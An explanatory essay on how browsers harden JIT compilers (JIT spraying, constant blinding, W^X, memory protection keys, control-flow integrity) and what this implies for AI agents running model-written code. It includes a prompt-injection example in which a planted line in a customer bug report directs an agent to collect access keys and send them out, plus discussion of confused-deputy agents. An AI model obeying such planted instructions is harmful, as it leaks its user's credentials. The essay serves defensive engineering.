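# Lessons from browser JIT hardening for executing code written by AI models

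## Code generated while a program runs, in browsers and in AI agents

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a script into machine code while the script is running. All the major web browsers have JIT compilers in their JavaScript engines, which run the scripts on web pages. Google's Chrome uses the V8 engine, Mozilla's Firefox uses SpiderMonkey and Apple's Safari uses JavaScriptCore. Opening a page is enough to start this process, so browsers constantly execute machine code that the engine has just generated from a stranger's script and that nobody has reviewed. Attackers write some of these scripts, and browser makers have spent years building defences against them, which engineers call hardening. Much of the record of this work is public, including the designs, the bugs and the attacks that succeeded despite the defences.

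AI agents now produce another kind of unreviewed code. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, taking actions such as writing a program, running it and reading the result. It often works on a machine that holds the user's files and passwords. How much people who run agents can learn from browser JIT hardening depends on how similar the two situations are.

### From script to machine code

Suppose a web shop's page has a function that adds up the prices in a basket. V8 first turns the function into bytecode, a compact intermediate form, which an interpreter called Ignition executes step by step. Interpreted code starts quickly but runs slowly, so if the page calls the function often, V8 passes it on to compilers. The V8 developers' post *Maglev* describes three of them. Sparkplug translates bytecode almost instantly but optimises very little. Maglev takes roughly ten times as long to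 compile and produces faster code. TurboFan takes about ten times as long again, so V8 saves it for the code that runs most. Engineers call these levels tiers. SpiderMonkey has similar tiers, and *Mohabi* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) counts nine separate execution engines inside it, including those for regular expressions and for WebAssembly, a binary format for programs on the web.

All this machinery makes code run faster. In the V8 developers' measurements, TurboFan made JetStream, a suite of mostly computational scripts, run 4.35 times as fast. Speedometer, which simulates a person using web applications, ran a little over 1.5 times as fast.

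Most of that speed comes from guessing. JavaScript does not declare types, so a plus sign may mean adding two numbers or joining two pieces of text, and code that allowed for every case would be slow. Ignition therefore records the types and object layouts that occur as the program runs, and the optimising compilers generate code for those. WebKit's *Speculation in JavaScriptCore* describes the same principle in Safari's engine. If every item in the basket has so far had the same layout, Maglev emits one check that the next item has it too, followed by a fast read from a fixed position. It omits later layout checks on the same item. For some facts, Maglev emits no check. Instead, V8 records that the compiled code depends on the fact and discards the code if the fact changes.

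If one price arrives as text, the check fails and execution jumps to an exit at the end of the compiled function. V8 then rebuilds the state that its interpreter, Ignition, would have had at that exact point, and Ignition carries on from the right instruction. V8's documentation calls this deoptimization. Rebuilding the state is fiddly because the compiled code may have merged several functions into one, or kept an object's contents in processor registers without ever creating the object in memory. The visitor to the shop notices at most a short delay.

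Optimising compilers also remove checks that they classify as redundant. JavaScript requires a bounds check on every array access to test whether the requested position lies inside the array. As Sharma and colleagues explain, a JIT compiler removes this check when its analysis of the possible values proves that the position cannot fall outside the array. If that proof is wrong, no check remains to catch the error, whereas a wrong guess about types is still caught and only slows the program.

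### Memory corruption and the exploit chain

An access outside an array is one form of memory corruption, a bug that lets a program write where it should not in its own memory. *SoK*, by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), sets out a general model of such attacks. An attack starts with a pointer, a stored memory address, that points past the end of an object or to an object the program has already discarded. Reading through this pointer can leak secrets, and writing through it can change the program's code, an address the program will shortly jump to, or plain data. In the paper's example of changing plain data, an attacker gains privileges without introducing any code by flipping a variable that records whether a user is an administrator.

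Two general defences are now standard. In one, the processor blocks execution of memory pages that hold data and blocks writes to pages that hold code. This rule is called W^X, "write xor execute", because a page may be writable or executable but never both. The other, address randomisation, places the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can redirect a jump does not know where to aim it. The PaX project published the first design for address randomisation, for Linux, in 2001.

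Attackers can bypass both defenses. They can chain together code fragments already in the program, and a single leaked address may reveal the memory layout. A JIT compiler is also hard to combine with W^X because it has to write code and then run it. Szekeres and colleagues noted that the generated code therefore spends some time on a writable page, and engine developers have been working on this problem ever since.

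A successful attack on a browser usually takes several steps. *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (Groß, 2024), conference slides from Google's V8 security team, shows the typical sequence for Chrome. A bug in V8 lets a script corrupt some memory. The attacker uses this to read and write anywhere in the process, and then to run code of their choosing there. All of this happens in the renderer process, the low-privilege operating-system process in which a browser runs a web page, so the attacker needs another bug to reach the rest of the machine. The V8 sandbox, which confines the engine's heap to one region of the process, adds another obstacle in the middle of the sequence.

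The JavaScript engine is a common entry point for attackers, though not the only one. According to V8's engineers, every Chrome exploit caught in real use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer process, and 60% began in V8. Such attacks have continued. Markovic (2026), in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*, reported an out-of-bounds write in V8 that let a remote attacker run code "inside the sandbox", partway along the exploit chain. It was Chrome's seventh zero-day of 2026 (a zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists). Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, reported the eighth in November. That flaw was in Chrome's XML component and was unrelated to the compiler.

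*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, provides the best recent evidence on how attackers escape the renderer process. It reports that all the browser sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 went through components of the operating system or the hardware, such as graphics drivers. None was a generic break of the browser's own sandbox. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the 90 zero-days that the group tracked that year. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening works, but they also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding, and the count cannot distinguish between these explanations.

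### A compiler that takes its input from the attacker

Memory-safe languages such as Rust are a good remedy for memory corruption in most software, but Groß explains why they fall short for a JavaScript engine. Their compilers reject programs that could misuse memory or insert checks that stop them. The compiler can guarantee memory safety in an ordinary application because developers write and compile the code before an attacker can interact with it, and the attacker controls only the data. In a JavaScript engine, the attacker also supplies the code and can therefore attack the compiler that processes it.

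The V8 engineers illustrate the difference with an invented array function named after the counting game fizzbuzz. It goes through a list, converts each entry to a number, and replaces multiples of 3 with "fizz", multiples of 5 with "buzz" and multiples of both with "fizzbuzz". The conversion is unsafe because JavaScript lets an entry be an object with its own conversion routine, written by whoever wrote the page. That routine can do anything a script can do, including cutting the list down to a single entry. If this happens when the function is far down the list, the function still writes its word at the old position, in memory that no longer belongs to the list.

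If a programmer had written this function by hand in C++, the mistake would be a missing bounds check before the write. The programmer might leave it out because the function had just read from the same position. Rust would probably have prevented the bug. If the function is instead ordinary JavaScript that an optimising compiler translates, there are two checks on that position, one before the read and one before the write. The compiler deletes the second as redundant, which would be correct if nothing could happen between them. But a script can run during the conversion step, and the compiler's rules for that step omit this possibility.

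Rewriting the compiler in Rust would not help, because the compiler's own memory accesses are all valid. It applies a faulty rule and emits well-formed machine code that makes the stray write when the processor runs it. Rust's guarantees do not cover that code. The V8 engineers concede that the example is artificially simple and that this pattern has almost disappeared. Sharma and colleagues point to real bugs in the analysis of array indices that had the same effect.

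Nobody knows how to write a fast optimising compiler without logic errors, and any of those errors may corrupt memory. Groß therefore accepts that some memory will be corrupted and limits which memory that can be.

### How an agent writes and runs code

In an agent, a language model writes the code and ordinary software runs it. Developers call that software a scaffold or harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, memory, sandboxes, permission boundaries and execution loops among the parts of a harness.

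Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Seven of them rely mainly on one cycle. The model writes its reasoning and requests a tool, such as a file search or a shell command. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then takes its next step. The cycle stops when the model signals that it has finished or when a budget runs out. Nine of the 13 agents leave the choice of tool to the model throughout. At the other extreme, Aider has the user pick the files and gives the model no tools to call. But even Aider runs the tests after each edit and returns any errors to the model, repeatedly if needed, without consulting the user. The study didn't cover closed products such as Cursor, so these counts may not apply to them.

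How much damage the cycle can do depends on where the code runs and what it can reach from there. When a developer asks a local coding agent to fix a bug that a customer has reported, the agent reads the report, searches the project, writes a patch and perhaps a throwaway script that reproduces the bug, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. Rombaut distinguishes four places where an agent's commands may run: directly on the host machine, in a restricted subprocess, in a container, or on a remote machine. On the host, with no further restriction, they run with the developer's own permissions, so they can read whatever the developer can. On a typical work machine, that includes the keys to other systems.

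A cloud code runner executes the model's code on a provider's computers. For example, when a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the model writes a short program, the provider's server runs it, and the model reads the output or error message and revises the program. The program can't reach the user's laptop, but the provider runs programs for many customers on shared hardware. It has to use isolates, containers or virtual machines to keep each program away from the others and from the provider's own network.

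A browser agent operates a browser for its user. It may read a page as a picture or as the DOM, the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's source, and it responds with clicks, keystrokes or short scripts. Fu and colleagues include such agents in their survey because the interface commands are code that the agent generates and executes. If the agent works in the user's ordinary browser, the user is already logged in to mail, shops and perhaps a bank. Browsers keep websites apart, even running them in separate operating-system processes, but an agent that reads one site and then acts on another carries text from the first to the second.

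### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In each of these settings the agent reads material that its user did not write. The customer's fault report might contain an instruction for any AI system that reads it to look for access keys and post them to a certain address. If the agent complies, this is a successful prompt injection, in which text planted in material that an agent reads makes the agent follow instructions from someone other than its user.

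Prompt injection partly resembles the older problem of separating code from data in memory. A processor can refuse to execute a page marked as data. A language model, however, receives the user's request and the customer's report as one sequence of text, and no hardware bit stops part of it from acting as an instruction. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and they put markers around untrusted text. Both measures make an injection less likely to work, but they are weaker than a rule that the processor enforces on every memory access.

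A successful injection creates a confused deputy, an older term for a trusted program that is led to use its own authority for an untrusted party. In the textbook example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file because it logs its own use there. A user without that permission names the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Browsers can have confused deputies too. Sharma and colleagues worry that a compromised JavaScript engine could pass misleading values to the browser's DOM code, which lies outside their sandbox, so they add checks to the code that connects the two.

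The agent that posts the developer's keys is a clear example of a confused deputy. It has permission to read the file and use the network. No memory is corrupted, and the script it writes may have no bugs. An agent can also cause this kind of harm without an attacker, since a model that misreads its task can delete the wrong directory with the same permissions.

### Three questions for each defence

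*SoK*, by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, argues that defences against memory corruption are fragile, meaning they are prone to fail once an assumption about their deployment, their attackers or their neighbouring defences stops holding. In one case, C or C++ programs were protected by control-flow integrity, which restricts where a program may jump. Rewriting parts of such a program in Rust could let attackers take control, although Rust and control-flow integrity each guard against that attack on their own. The paper is about memory errors, but it seems safe to infer that moving a defence from browsers to agents disturbs more assumptions than a partial rewrite does.

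In describing how they test their sandbox, the V8 engineers say they want a clear statement of what the attacker can do, a definite boundary, and if possible an automatic way to tell that the boundary has failed. This suggests asking of any defence whom it treats as hostile, which boundary it defends, and what signals a failure. The answers are fairly settled for browsers, but those for agents are inferences from how the systems work.

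| Setting | Who may be hostile | Boundary that matters | Signal of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser running a web page | The author of the page's script | Between the engine and the rest of the process, then between the renderer process and the machine | A crash, or a memory access outside the permitted region |
| Local coding agent | Authors of anything the agent reads; possibly the model | Between the agent's commands and the developer's files, keys and network | Often none, if the agent had permission |
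| Cloud code runner | The customer, or whoever influenced the customer's agent | Between one customer's program and everyone else's | Access to another customer's data or to the host |
| Browser agent | Authors of the pages it visits | Between the content of one site and the user's accounts on others | An action that the user did not want |

The cloud code runner is most like a browser. Its provider can treat the whole program as hostile, as a browser treats a script, and can specify in advance which memory, files and connections the program may not use. A local agent is harder to compare with a browser because the developer wants it to read the project, change files and run commands. Blocking everything dangerous would also block most of that work.

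Browsers and agents differ even more in how failures show up. The language standard defines what a script should do, so when compiled and interpreted code behave differently, one of them is wrong, and a program can detect the error by comparing them. No such standard defines what program an agent should write for a given request. When a local agent reads a file of access keys, the operating system records the same permitted read by a permitted user whether the task required it or instructions in a stranger's bug report led to it.

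## JIT spraying and randomising the constants in generated code

By 2010 the main operating systems used non-executable data pages and address randomisation. An attacker who found a memory corruption bug in a browser could often redirect a jump, but had no code of their own to jump to. Blazakis (2010), in *Interpreter Exploitation*, showed that a JIT compiler could provide that code. In this technique, called JIT spraying, the attacker gives the compiler an ordinary-looking script that makes it place bytes of the attacker's choice in executable memory. Blazakis demonstrated it on Adobe's Flash Player, a plug-in for animations and games then installed on 99% of computers with a web browser. Flash compiled scripts written in ActionScript, a relative of JavaScript.

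### Why predictable output defeated both protections

When a script assigns the number 305,419,896 (0x12345678 in hexadecimal) to a variable, the simplest place for the compiler to put the number is inside the machine instruction that uses it. The number's four bytes then become part of the generated code.

On the x86 processors found in most PCs, instructions vary in length and nothing in memory marks where each one starts. The processor decodes whatever bytes it finds at the address it jumps to. If it jumps partway into an instruction, to the first byte of a constant, it treats the constant as an instruction. An attacker can therefore choose a script's constants so that the compiled code does the script's harmless arithmetic when run from the first byte, but runs the attacker's program when started from the second.

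The ban on executing data did not help, because the compiler, the one component allowed to create code, had written these bytes as code. Address randomisation failed because the script could make the compiler produce the same function repeatedly until copies filled much of memory, which gave a jump to a guessed address a fair chance of hitting one. *A Call to ARMs* (Lian, Shacham and Savage, 2017) reports that a jump that lands in such code succeeds nearly 80% of the time. The attack relied on the compiler producing the same bytes from the same script on every computer, so that the attacker could work out the second reading in advance.

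JIT spraying still needs a separate bug that redirects a jump. Where guessing an address was unreliable, Blazakis could infer it from the order in which Flash listed a dictionary's entries, but the combined attack took five to ten minutes. Blazakis saw the attack's complexity as evidence that the two protections made attacks harder, even though neither had stopped this one.

### Constant blinding

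Constant blinding stores a script's constants in masked form so that their original bytes never appear in the generated code. The compiler usually masks each constant by combining it with a key using exclusive or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. XORing the result with the same key restores the constant.

Suppose the script contains 0x12345678 and the compiler picks the key 0x0F0F0F0F. (A real key would look random, but this one keeps the arithmetic simple.) The first byte of the constant, 0x12, is 00010010 in binary, and the first byte of the key is 00001111. XOR puts a 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 00011101, or 0x1D. The other three bytes give 0x3B, 0x59 and 0x77, so the compiler stores 0x1D3B5977. It then emits two instructions instead of one. The first loads 0x1D3B5977 into a register, and the second XORs the register with 0x0F0F0F0F.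 At run time the register then holds 0x12345678, so the script's result is unchanged.

The key is also in the generated code, but the attacker did not choose it and cannot know it in advance. For a 32-bit constant, the chance of guessing the key is one in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. If an attack needs *n* such constants and each has its own key, the chance falls to one in 2³²ⁿ. Lian and colleagues found that V8 saved some work by using a single key for all the constants it compiled together, so one correct guess would have uncovered them all.

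Blinding protects much less against an attacker who can already read the process's memory. That attacker can make the engine compile new code repeatedly and check each result until the bytes are useful. Lian and colleagues concede this but argue that blinding is still worthwhile because it forces the attacker to find a second bug, one that leaks memory.

### Random padding, placement and limits on memory

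Other defences randomise the code's layout and some of the compiler's choices. An engine can insert no-ops, instructions that do nothing, at random points so that the attacker cannot predict the distance between two useful instructions. It can leave a random gap before each compiled function. It can also shuffle which processor registers hold which values, or where a function keeps its local variables.

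A limit on executable memory makes spraying itself less effective, since an attacker who can fill only a small part of memory will usually guess the wrong address. Firefox had no such limit when the researcher Rh01 reported the gap to its developers in *lack of executable-code quota allows full bypass of ASLR and DEP*. (ASLR is address randomisation, and DEP is non-executable data.) Mozilla (2017) rated the flaw critical and fixed it in Firefox 51. The fix placed all generated code at random addresses and capped it at 128 MB per process on 32-bit systems and 512 MB on 64-bit ones.

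A cap like this can easily miscount, as the developers' discussion of it shows. A 32-bit program has 4 GB of addresses, so 128 MB of code should cover one part in 32. But Windows allocates this memory at 64 KB intervals, which leaves 65,536 possible starting positions. An 8 KB module would count as only 8 KB towards the cap but occupy a whole position, so an attacker could fill 16,384 positions, or one in four. The developers therefore rounded every allocation up to 64 KB before counting it, which restored the ratio of one in 32. A later report on Mozilla's bug tracker demonstrated that code could still land at predictable addresses in 32-bit Firefox on Windows, and the reporter asked for random padding and constant blinding as well.

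### What the engines left unblinded

Browser makers knew about blinding by 2011. That year the Mozilla engineer cdleary, in *JIT hardening*, listed seven defences and tested several. Blinding only the simplest kind of constant slowed one benchmark by 2–3%. Reviewers approved several patches, but another developer wrote that the benefit seemed to be mostly marketing, and a third argued that only a sandbox around web content would make the JIT compiler secure. Mozilla eventually closed the list as incomplete. *Land JIT Hardening Constant Blinding*, a later proposal by tjr, suggested making blinding an option that was off by default if it hurt performance too much. Mozilla rejected that too, around 2023.

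Engines that did adopt blinding applied it selectively. Hunt (2012), in *At basic support for constant blinding to the JIT*, introduced it to WebKit on 5 March 2012 and three days later posted a patch for 64-bit values that the first version had missed. WebKit's engine, JavaScriptCore, blinded only some kinds of constant, and each of those with a probability of one in 64.

Internet Explorer's engine, Chakra, blinded every constant longer than two bytes. *The Devil is in the Constants* (Athanasakis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2015) showed that the JIT compiler could be made to produce all the code fragments needed for an attack from one- and two-byte constants, even if the browser's own program files contained none that an attacker could chain together. Firefox, which had no blinding, was vulnerable to the same approach. No public exploits existed for the browser versions tested, so the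 researchers planted a memory bug in each, modelled on an older Internet Explorer flaw. Their result therefore shows what the defences would fail to stop once an attacker had a suitable bug.

The exemption for short constants was deliberate, but Maisuradze, Backes and Rossow (2017), in *Dachshund*, found that some large constants also appeared unchanged in the generated code. Their tool generated random scripts containing recognisable 32-bit numbers, had the browser compile them, and searched the machine code for those numbers. In two hours per browser, it found 124 surviving constants in Chrome and 58 in Edge, which then also used Chakra. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 22 distinct cases in Chrome and 21 in Edge, including common constructs such as a number passed to a function or returned from one.

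All of Chrome's surviving constants came from its optimising compiler. An optimiser looks for calculations it can do in advance, and unmasking a constant is one of them. If blinding happens too early, a later stage can undo it.

Maisuradze and colleagues ran into the same problem when they built a web proxy that defends the browser by rewriting scripts before they reach it. Splitting each constant into two parts did not work because the compiler would put them back together. Instead, the proxy replaced each constant with a variable that the script sets twice, first to some other number and then to the real one. Because the variable is set twice, the optimiser cannot treat it as a constant, so the compiled code looks up the value at run time instead of containing it. In benchmarks, the rewritten scripts took 22% longer on average.

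### Attacks that need no constants

*Too LeJIT to Quit* (Lian, Shacham and Savage, 2015) demonstrated a JIT spraying attack on JavaScriptCore on ARM, the type of processor most phones use. Researchers had assumed that JIT spraying was specific to x86, because it seemed to depend on instructions of varying length and ARM's original instructions all have the same length. But many 32-bit ARM chips also support Thumb-2, a compact instruction set that mixes two-byte and four-byte instructions. JavaScriptCore generated Thumb-2 code, so the processor could read the same bytes in more than one way, as on x86.

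Two years later Lian and colleagues attacked V8 on ARM by reusing an ordinary instruction that the compiler emits, executed as the compiler intended. They had planted a bug in V8 that let them jump to it. The attack used no chosen constants or misread instructions, so blinding had nothing to mask.

The same paper contains the most useful measurements of how the defences affect performance. Lian and colleagues built five of them into Firefox's engine, SpiderMonkey, and ran three benchmark suites 100 times for each version. After optimisation, they blinded every constant that came from the script, whatever its size. They also estimated how likely known attacks were to succeed against each defence, compared with an engine with none.

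| Defence | Slowdown on x86-64 | Slowdown on 32-bit ARM | Blazakis's attack: chance of success left | V8 attack on ARM: chance of success left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling registers | −1.06% | 0.78% | 92.9% | 0.91% |
| Constant blinding | 1.39% | 3.99% | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁷% | 100% |
| Shuffling local variables | −0.52% | −1.06% | 100% | 6.25% |
| Random no-ops | 0.92% | 1.59% | 30.1% | 3.70% |
| Random gap before each function | −1.15% | 0.34% | 100% | 0.23% |
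| All five together | 4.56% | 4.88% | not estimated | not estimated |

Negative figures mean the benchmarks ran slightly faster. In 2011, cdleary saw a small speed-up from no-ops and suspected noise or a lucky alignment of the code. The five defences together also made the generated code 8.6% larger on x86-64 and 18% larger on ARM.

Blinding makes Blazakis's attack practically impossible but does not affect the V8 attack, while a random gap does the reverse. Lian and colleagues therefore recommend using all five defences at full strength, because attackers will eventually exploit whatever an engine leaves predictable.

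These overheads are far below the 15–80% that Athanasakis and colleagues estimated for blinding short constants. They counted the instructions that contain a constant and added the processor time that unmasking would take according to Intel's manual. Their count includes numbers that the compiler chose, such as the position of a field inside an object. Lian and colleagues left such numbers unblinded, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The 2–3% that Mozilla saw in 2011 is much closer to the measured figures. A few per cent was still more than some engine developers would accept, because they compete closely on speed.

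*SoK: Make JIT-Spray Great Again* (Gawlik and Holz, 2018) surveys the attacks and defences and treats JIT spraying as one of several ways to abuse a JIT compiler. It also points to the steady stream of critical bugs in the compilers. Such a bug can let a script read memory, including the blinding keys, which makes blinding less effective against an attacker who can exploit it.

Blinding is still in use. *Look Ma, No Constants* (Berlakovich, Neugschwandtner and Barany, 2022) presents a version for GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages. In WebKit, *Only CPU(X86_64) should do constant blinding* (Lam, 2023) restricted blinding to 64-bit x86 processors because it is "not relevant" where instructions have a fixed alignment. That reasoning fits 64-bit ARM code, which has no equivalent of Thumb-2.

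### Comparing JIT spraying with prompt injection

The papers on JIT spraying do not discuss AI agents, so any comparison with prompt injection is an inference from how the two attacks work.

In both JIT spraying and prompt injection, the attacker supplies only data, and a trusted program turns it into code. Flash's compiler wrote the attacker's bytes to an executable page, which the operating system allowed because JIT compilers have to write executable code. When a customer's fault report contains a planted instruction to collect access keys, the developer's agent writes the script to do it, and the script runs with the developer's permissions. Checking who produced the code would not detect either attack.

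The attackers want different things from the code, though. A JIT-spraying script is harmless when the processor executes it as the language defines. The attacker needs certain bytes in memory and doesn't care what the script computes, so blinding can remove those bytes and leave every legitimate script working. The compiler can apply it without knowing what a script is for, because XORing a number twice with the same key always restores it.

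With prompt injection, the harm comes from what the script does when it runs correctly. Suppose the agent has written ten lines of Python that read a key file and send its contents to an outside address. Renaming the variables, translating the script into another language or compiling it with every constant blinded would still let the keys leave the machine, as long as the new version does the same thing as the old one. Any rewrite that prevents this has to change what the script does, so a person or a program must decide which behaviour to remove. A developer moving a key to a new server might want the same ten lines.

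Random variation gives little protection either, even though language models often produce different code from one run to the next. JIT spraying requires the attacker to predict exact bytes, whereas a planted instruction succeeds if the model writes any of the many programs that would send the keys. The attacker can also repeat the attempt. An instruction that works only once in a hundred tries should still succeed about ten times if it is placed in a thousand fault reports.

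Like the rewriting proxy, a filter could change the generator's input, paraphrasing every fault report before the agent reads it. This might defeat an injection that depends on an exact string of characters, but a faithful paraphrase would preserve a request to send the keys. A quota on output doesn't transfer well either, because spraying takes a great deal of generated code, whereas one short network request can leak a key.

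Agents can cause a problem similar to the one optimisers caused for blinding. A reviewer may approve a script that the agent then edits, or the script may download more code when it runs. In both cases, the machine executes code that the reviewer has not checked. Browser engineers have addressed this problem with validators, which check generated code against fixed rules just before it is allowed to run.

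The most general lesson is that code from a trusted generator is not necessarily trustworthy. Flash's compiler translated the script correctly, but the constants in the compiled code still came from a stranger. Similarly, the permissions of an agent's script should depend on what the agent read before writing it, however reliable the model is. If the agent has just read a customer's fault report, its next script should get no more access than the developer would give to a script sent in by that customer. Applied strictly, this rule would restrict agents that fix bugs or answer mail for much of their work, because they read strangers' text all day.

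## Separating the right to write code from the right to run it

Constant blinding does not help against an attacker who can overwrite generated code directly. If a bug lets a script write anywhere in the process, and the compiled code is on a page that is both writable and executable, the attacker can replace the code and wait for the engine to run it. W^X forbids such pages, but for years engines exempted generated code because JIT compilers keep adding to that code and changing it.

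### Switching a page between writing and running

When Mozilla ended the exemption in Firefox, almost all JIT compilers still used pages that were both writable and executable, according to de Mooij's *W^X JIT-code enabled in Firefox*. Engines often patch code they have already generated, and a permanently writable page makes this fast. For example, the compiled code for the web shop's basket function may contain an inline cache, which is code that handles the item layouts encountered so far. When an item with a new layout appears, the engine generates code for it and redirects a jump to that code.

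Under W^X, generated code normally sits on pages that the processor can execute but no thread can write to. To patch it, the engine has to:

1. ask the operating system to make the page writable, which also makes it non-executable;
2. write the new instructions;
3. ask the operating system to make the page executable again, which removes write access.

Firefox tied the first and last steps to a C++ object. Creating the object unlocked the page. C++ destroyed the object automatically at the end of the block of code, which locked the page again, so a programmer could not forget to do it. De Mooij also hoped the rule would expose bugs, because a stray write crashes the browser at once if the page is locked but may otherwise do its damage much later.

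Separating write and execute permissions slowed Firefox by less than 1% on the Kraken and Octane benchmark suites. On the older SunSpider suite, the slowdown was under 3% on Windows and Linux and under 4% on OS X, where changing a page's permissions takes longer. Most SunSpider tests finish in a few milliseconds, so any extra compilation time is noticeable.

Firefox's engine, SpiderMonkey, had some advantages here. Most functions on the web run fewer than about ten times, so SpiderMonkey never compiled them. Its simpler compiler also reached inline caches through addresses stored as data and could add a new case without patching code. De Mooij turned the protection on in Firefox's Nightly test builds and planned to ship it in Firefox 46.

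### What another thread can do in the meantime

The operating system changes a memory page's permissions for the whole process, so while one thread patches a page, every other thread can write to it too. A website can start extra threads with Web Workers, a standard browser feature. V8's post *Control-flow Integrity in V8* calls switching a page between writable and executable "inherently racy" because its engineers assume that an attacker can write to memory from a second thread at any moment. The attacker can write anywhere on the page, even if the engine only wants to change a few bytes. The page is not executable during the patch, but anything the attacker has written there remains when the engine makes it executable again.

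Dual mapping avoids the slow operating system calls needed to switch memory between writable and executable. The operating system maps the same physical memory to two addresses, one writable and the other executable. The compiler writes code through the first address and the processor runs it from the second, so neither address's permissions have to change.

The weakness is that the process now always has a writable view of its code, and an attacker who finds its address can use it. De Mooij therefore argued for putting the writable view in a separate process, although this would add complexity and require constant communication between the two processes. Developers wrote dual-mapping patches in 2010 for TraceMonkey, an earlier Firefox JIT compiler, but the patches were never merged. Sharma and colleagues have since revived the idea within a single process by keeping the writable view outside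 the sandbox that confines the engine.

### The retreat from page switching

In 2023 de Mooij, under the username jandem, proposed turning the protection off again. *Consider disabling code memory protection in the content process* gave two reasons. W^X added "a fair amount of overhead" to page loading and to the Speedometer 3 benchmark, and V8 had recently disabled its own version, both for speed and because there were known ways around it. Firefox 116 dropped W^X in content processes, Mozilla's name for renderer processes.

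The change went in twice, which produced an accidental experiment. The first version made Firefox crash because Macs with Apple's own ARM processors, known as Apple Silicon, do not allow pages that are writable and executable at once. Mozilla withdrew it and later landed a version that left those Macs alone. Its automated tests recorded what happened each time:

- With W^X off, Google Slides loaded 6% faster in one test, and an eBay page loaded 4% faster.
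- When W^X came back, the eBay page became 4% slower. A Reddit page's Speed Index, which measures how quickly visible content appears (lower is better), rose from 310 to 329.
- With W^X off again, the Reddit page's score fell from 330 to 312.

These figures come from alerts about tests whose results had clearly changed, so they don't show the average effect. They are still well above the 1% that de Mooij measured on Kraken and Octane. Loading a page is probably more like SunSpider, since the engine compiles many functions that run only briefly.

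Apple made a similar choice for Safari on Intel Macs. Degazio (2024), in *[JSC] Add optional mprotect mode for executable memory on Intel*, explained that JavaScriptCore did not rely on page protection there because switching permissions for every change was too slow. Degazio added page protection as an option for developers hunting for bugs and expected it to slow the engine by 10–30%. This simple version switched permissions around every write, whereas Mozilla's engineers had spent weeks removing unnecessary switches from Firefox, which may explain part of the difference.

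Dropping W^X is reasonable if an attacker who can write anywhere in the process would bypass it anyway, because W^X then slows every visitor's browser and adds only one step to the attack. But Sharma and colleagues report that some exploits depend on writable generated code, so the extra step has some value. Browsers without W^X also lose the early crash that de Mooij wanted.

### Permissions for one thread at a time

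Page switching is slow because each change requires a call to the operating system, and it is unsafe because the change applies to every thread. Memory protection keys address both problems. The engine labels its code pages with a key, and each thread has a processor register that sets the thread's access to pages with that key.

V8 tried this first for WebAssembly. Lehmann (2021), in *[wasm] Write-protection of generated code with PKEYs/PKU*, reported that page switching made compilation 3 to 10 times slower. Labelling a page with a key takes as long as an ordinary permission change, but the engine does it only once. A thread can then gain or give up write access by changing its own register, which takes around 20 processor cycles. Other threads can keep running the code but cannot write to it.

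Fast switching between permissions can also shorten the time for which code is writable. To make fewer operating system calls, V8's engineers had moved the code that unlocked memory out of loops, which left the memory unlocked for the whole loop. Lehmann acknowledged that this kept memory writable for longer, though probably without much effect on security.

*libmpk* (2018), a paper on making protection keys easier for programs to use, had already proposed protecting all of a JavaScript engine's generated code with a single key. When a thread unlocks that key to patch one page, every code page becomes writable, but only for that thread.

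This arrangement does not strictly satisfy W^X. Protection keys restrict reading and writing but not execution, so a thread that has unlocked the code can both write and run it. Apple Silicon is stricter. According to a comment in Chromium's source code, its switch moves all the JIT pages between writable and executable. The switch also applies to one thread at a time.

Even a fast, per-thread switch needs protection, because an attacker may try to make the program use it at the wrong moment. Apple's *Protecting code compiled just in time* requires browser engine developers to build the unlocking instructions directly into the code that writes to JIT memory, since a separate unlocking function would be a useful target. While the memory is unlocked, that code may not rely on variables stored on the stack, where an attacker might change them. Apple also advises developers to inspect the finished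 machine code to make sure the compiler has not put any of these variables on the stack.

The main drawback of protection keys is their limited availability. In comments on V8's 2022 plans, engineers said that about 20% of Chrome installations on Linux and 1% on ChromeOS supported them. Windows and macOS did not support the keys at all, and one commenter pointed out that Windows has the most desktop users.

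### V8's plans for control-flow integrity

Per-thread permissions stop an attacker from writing to the code pages directly, but the compiler still has to write to them, and the code it writes may already be corrupt. V8 assembles new machine code in a buffer in ordinary memory before copying it to an executable page. If an attacker changes the buffer before the copy, the compiler's own thread writes the altered code to the executable page. Locking the buffer too would only shift the attack to the pointer that leads to it, and then to whatever holds that pointer.

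V8's engineers planned to treat the compiler's output as untrusted, as part of a wider project on control-flow integrity, which limits where a program may jump. Their planning document, *V8 CFI Plans*, assumes that an attacker can already read and write, at any time, any memory that is not specially protected. The aim is to stop that attacker from running machine code of their choice.

Part of the work protects addresses already in memory. A shadow stack keeps return addresses where ordinary writes cannot reach them. On some ARM processors, a program can put a cryptographic signature in the unused bits of a pointer and check it before using the pointer. Landing pads are instructions that mark where an indirect jump may arrive. V8 has enabled landing pads and signed return addresses on ARM.

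The plan adds a validator that copies newly generated code into memory protected by a key, checks it there, and only then makes it executable. The code must not make system calls, jump outside an approved set of targets, or change the thread's key permissions. The validator allows code that can corrupt memory, because the attacker can do that already. In early tests the engineers saw no slowdown on JetStream or Speedometer.

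The validator runs in the same process as the attacker's script, so it needs a protected stack and protected records of where code is stored. An attacker can also undermine the validator without touching the code. If another thread passes a corrupted address to the operating system, the system might release protected memory and reallocate it without its protection. Sealing the memory, so that nobody can remove or remap it later, would prevent this but needs operating system support. The settings that turn security features on and off also have to be read-only.

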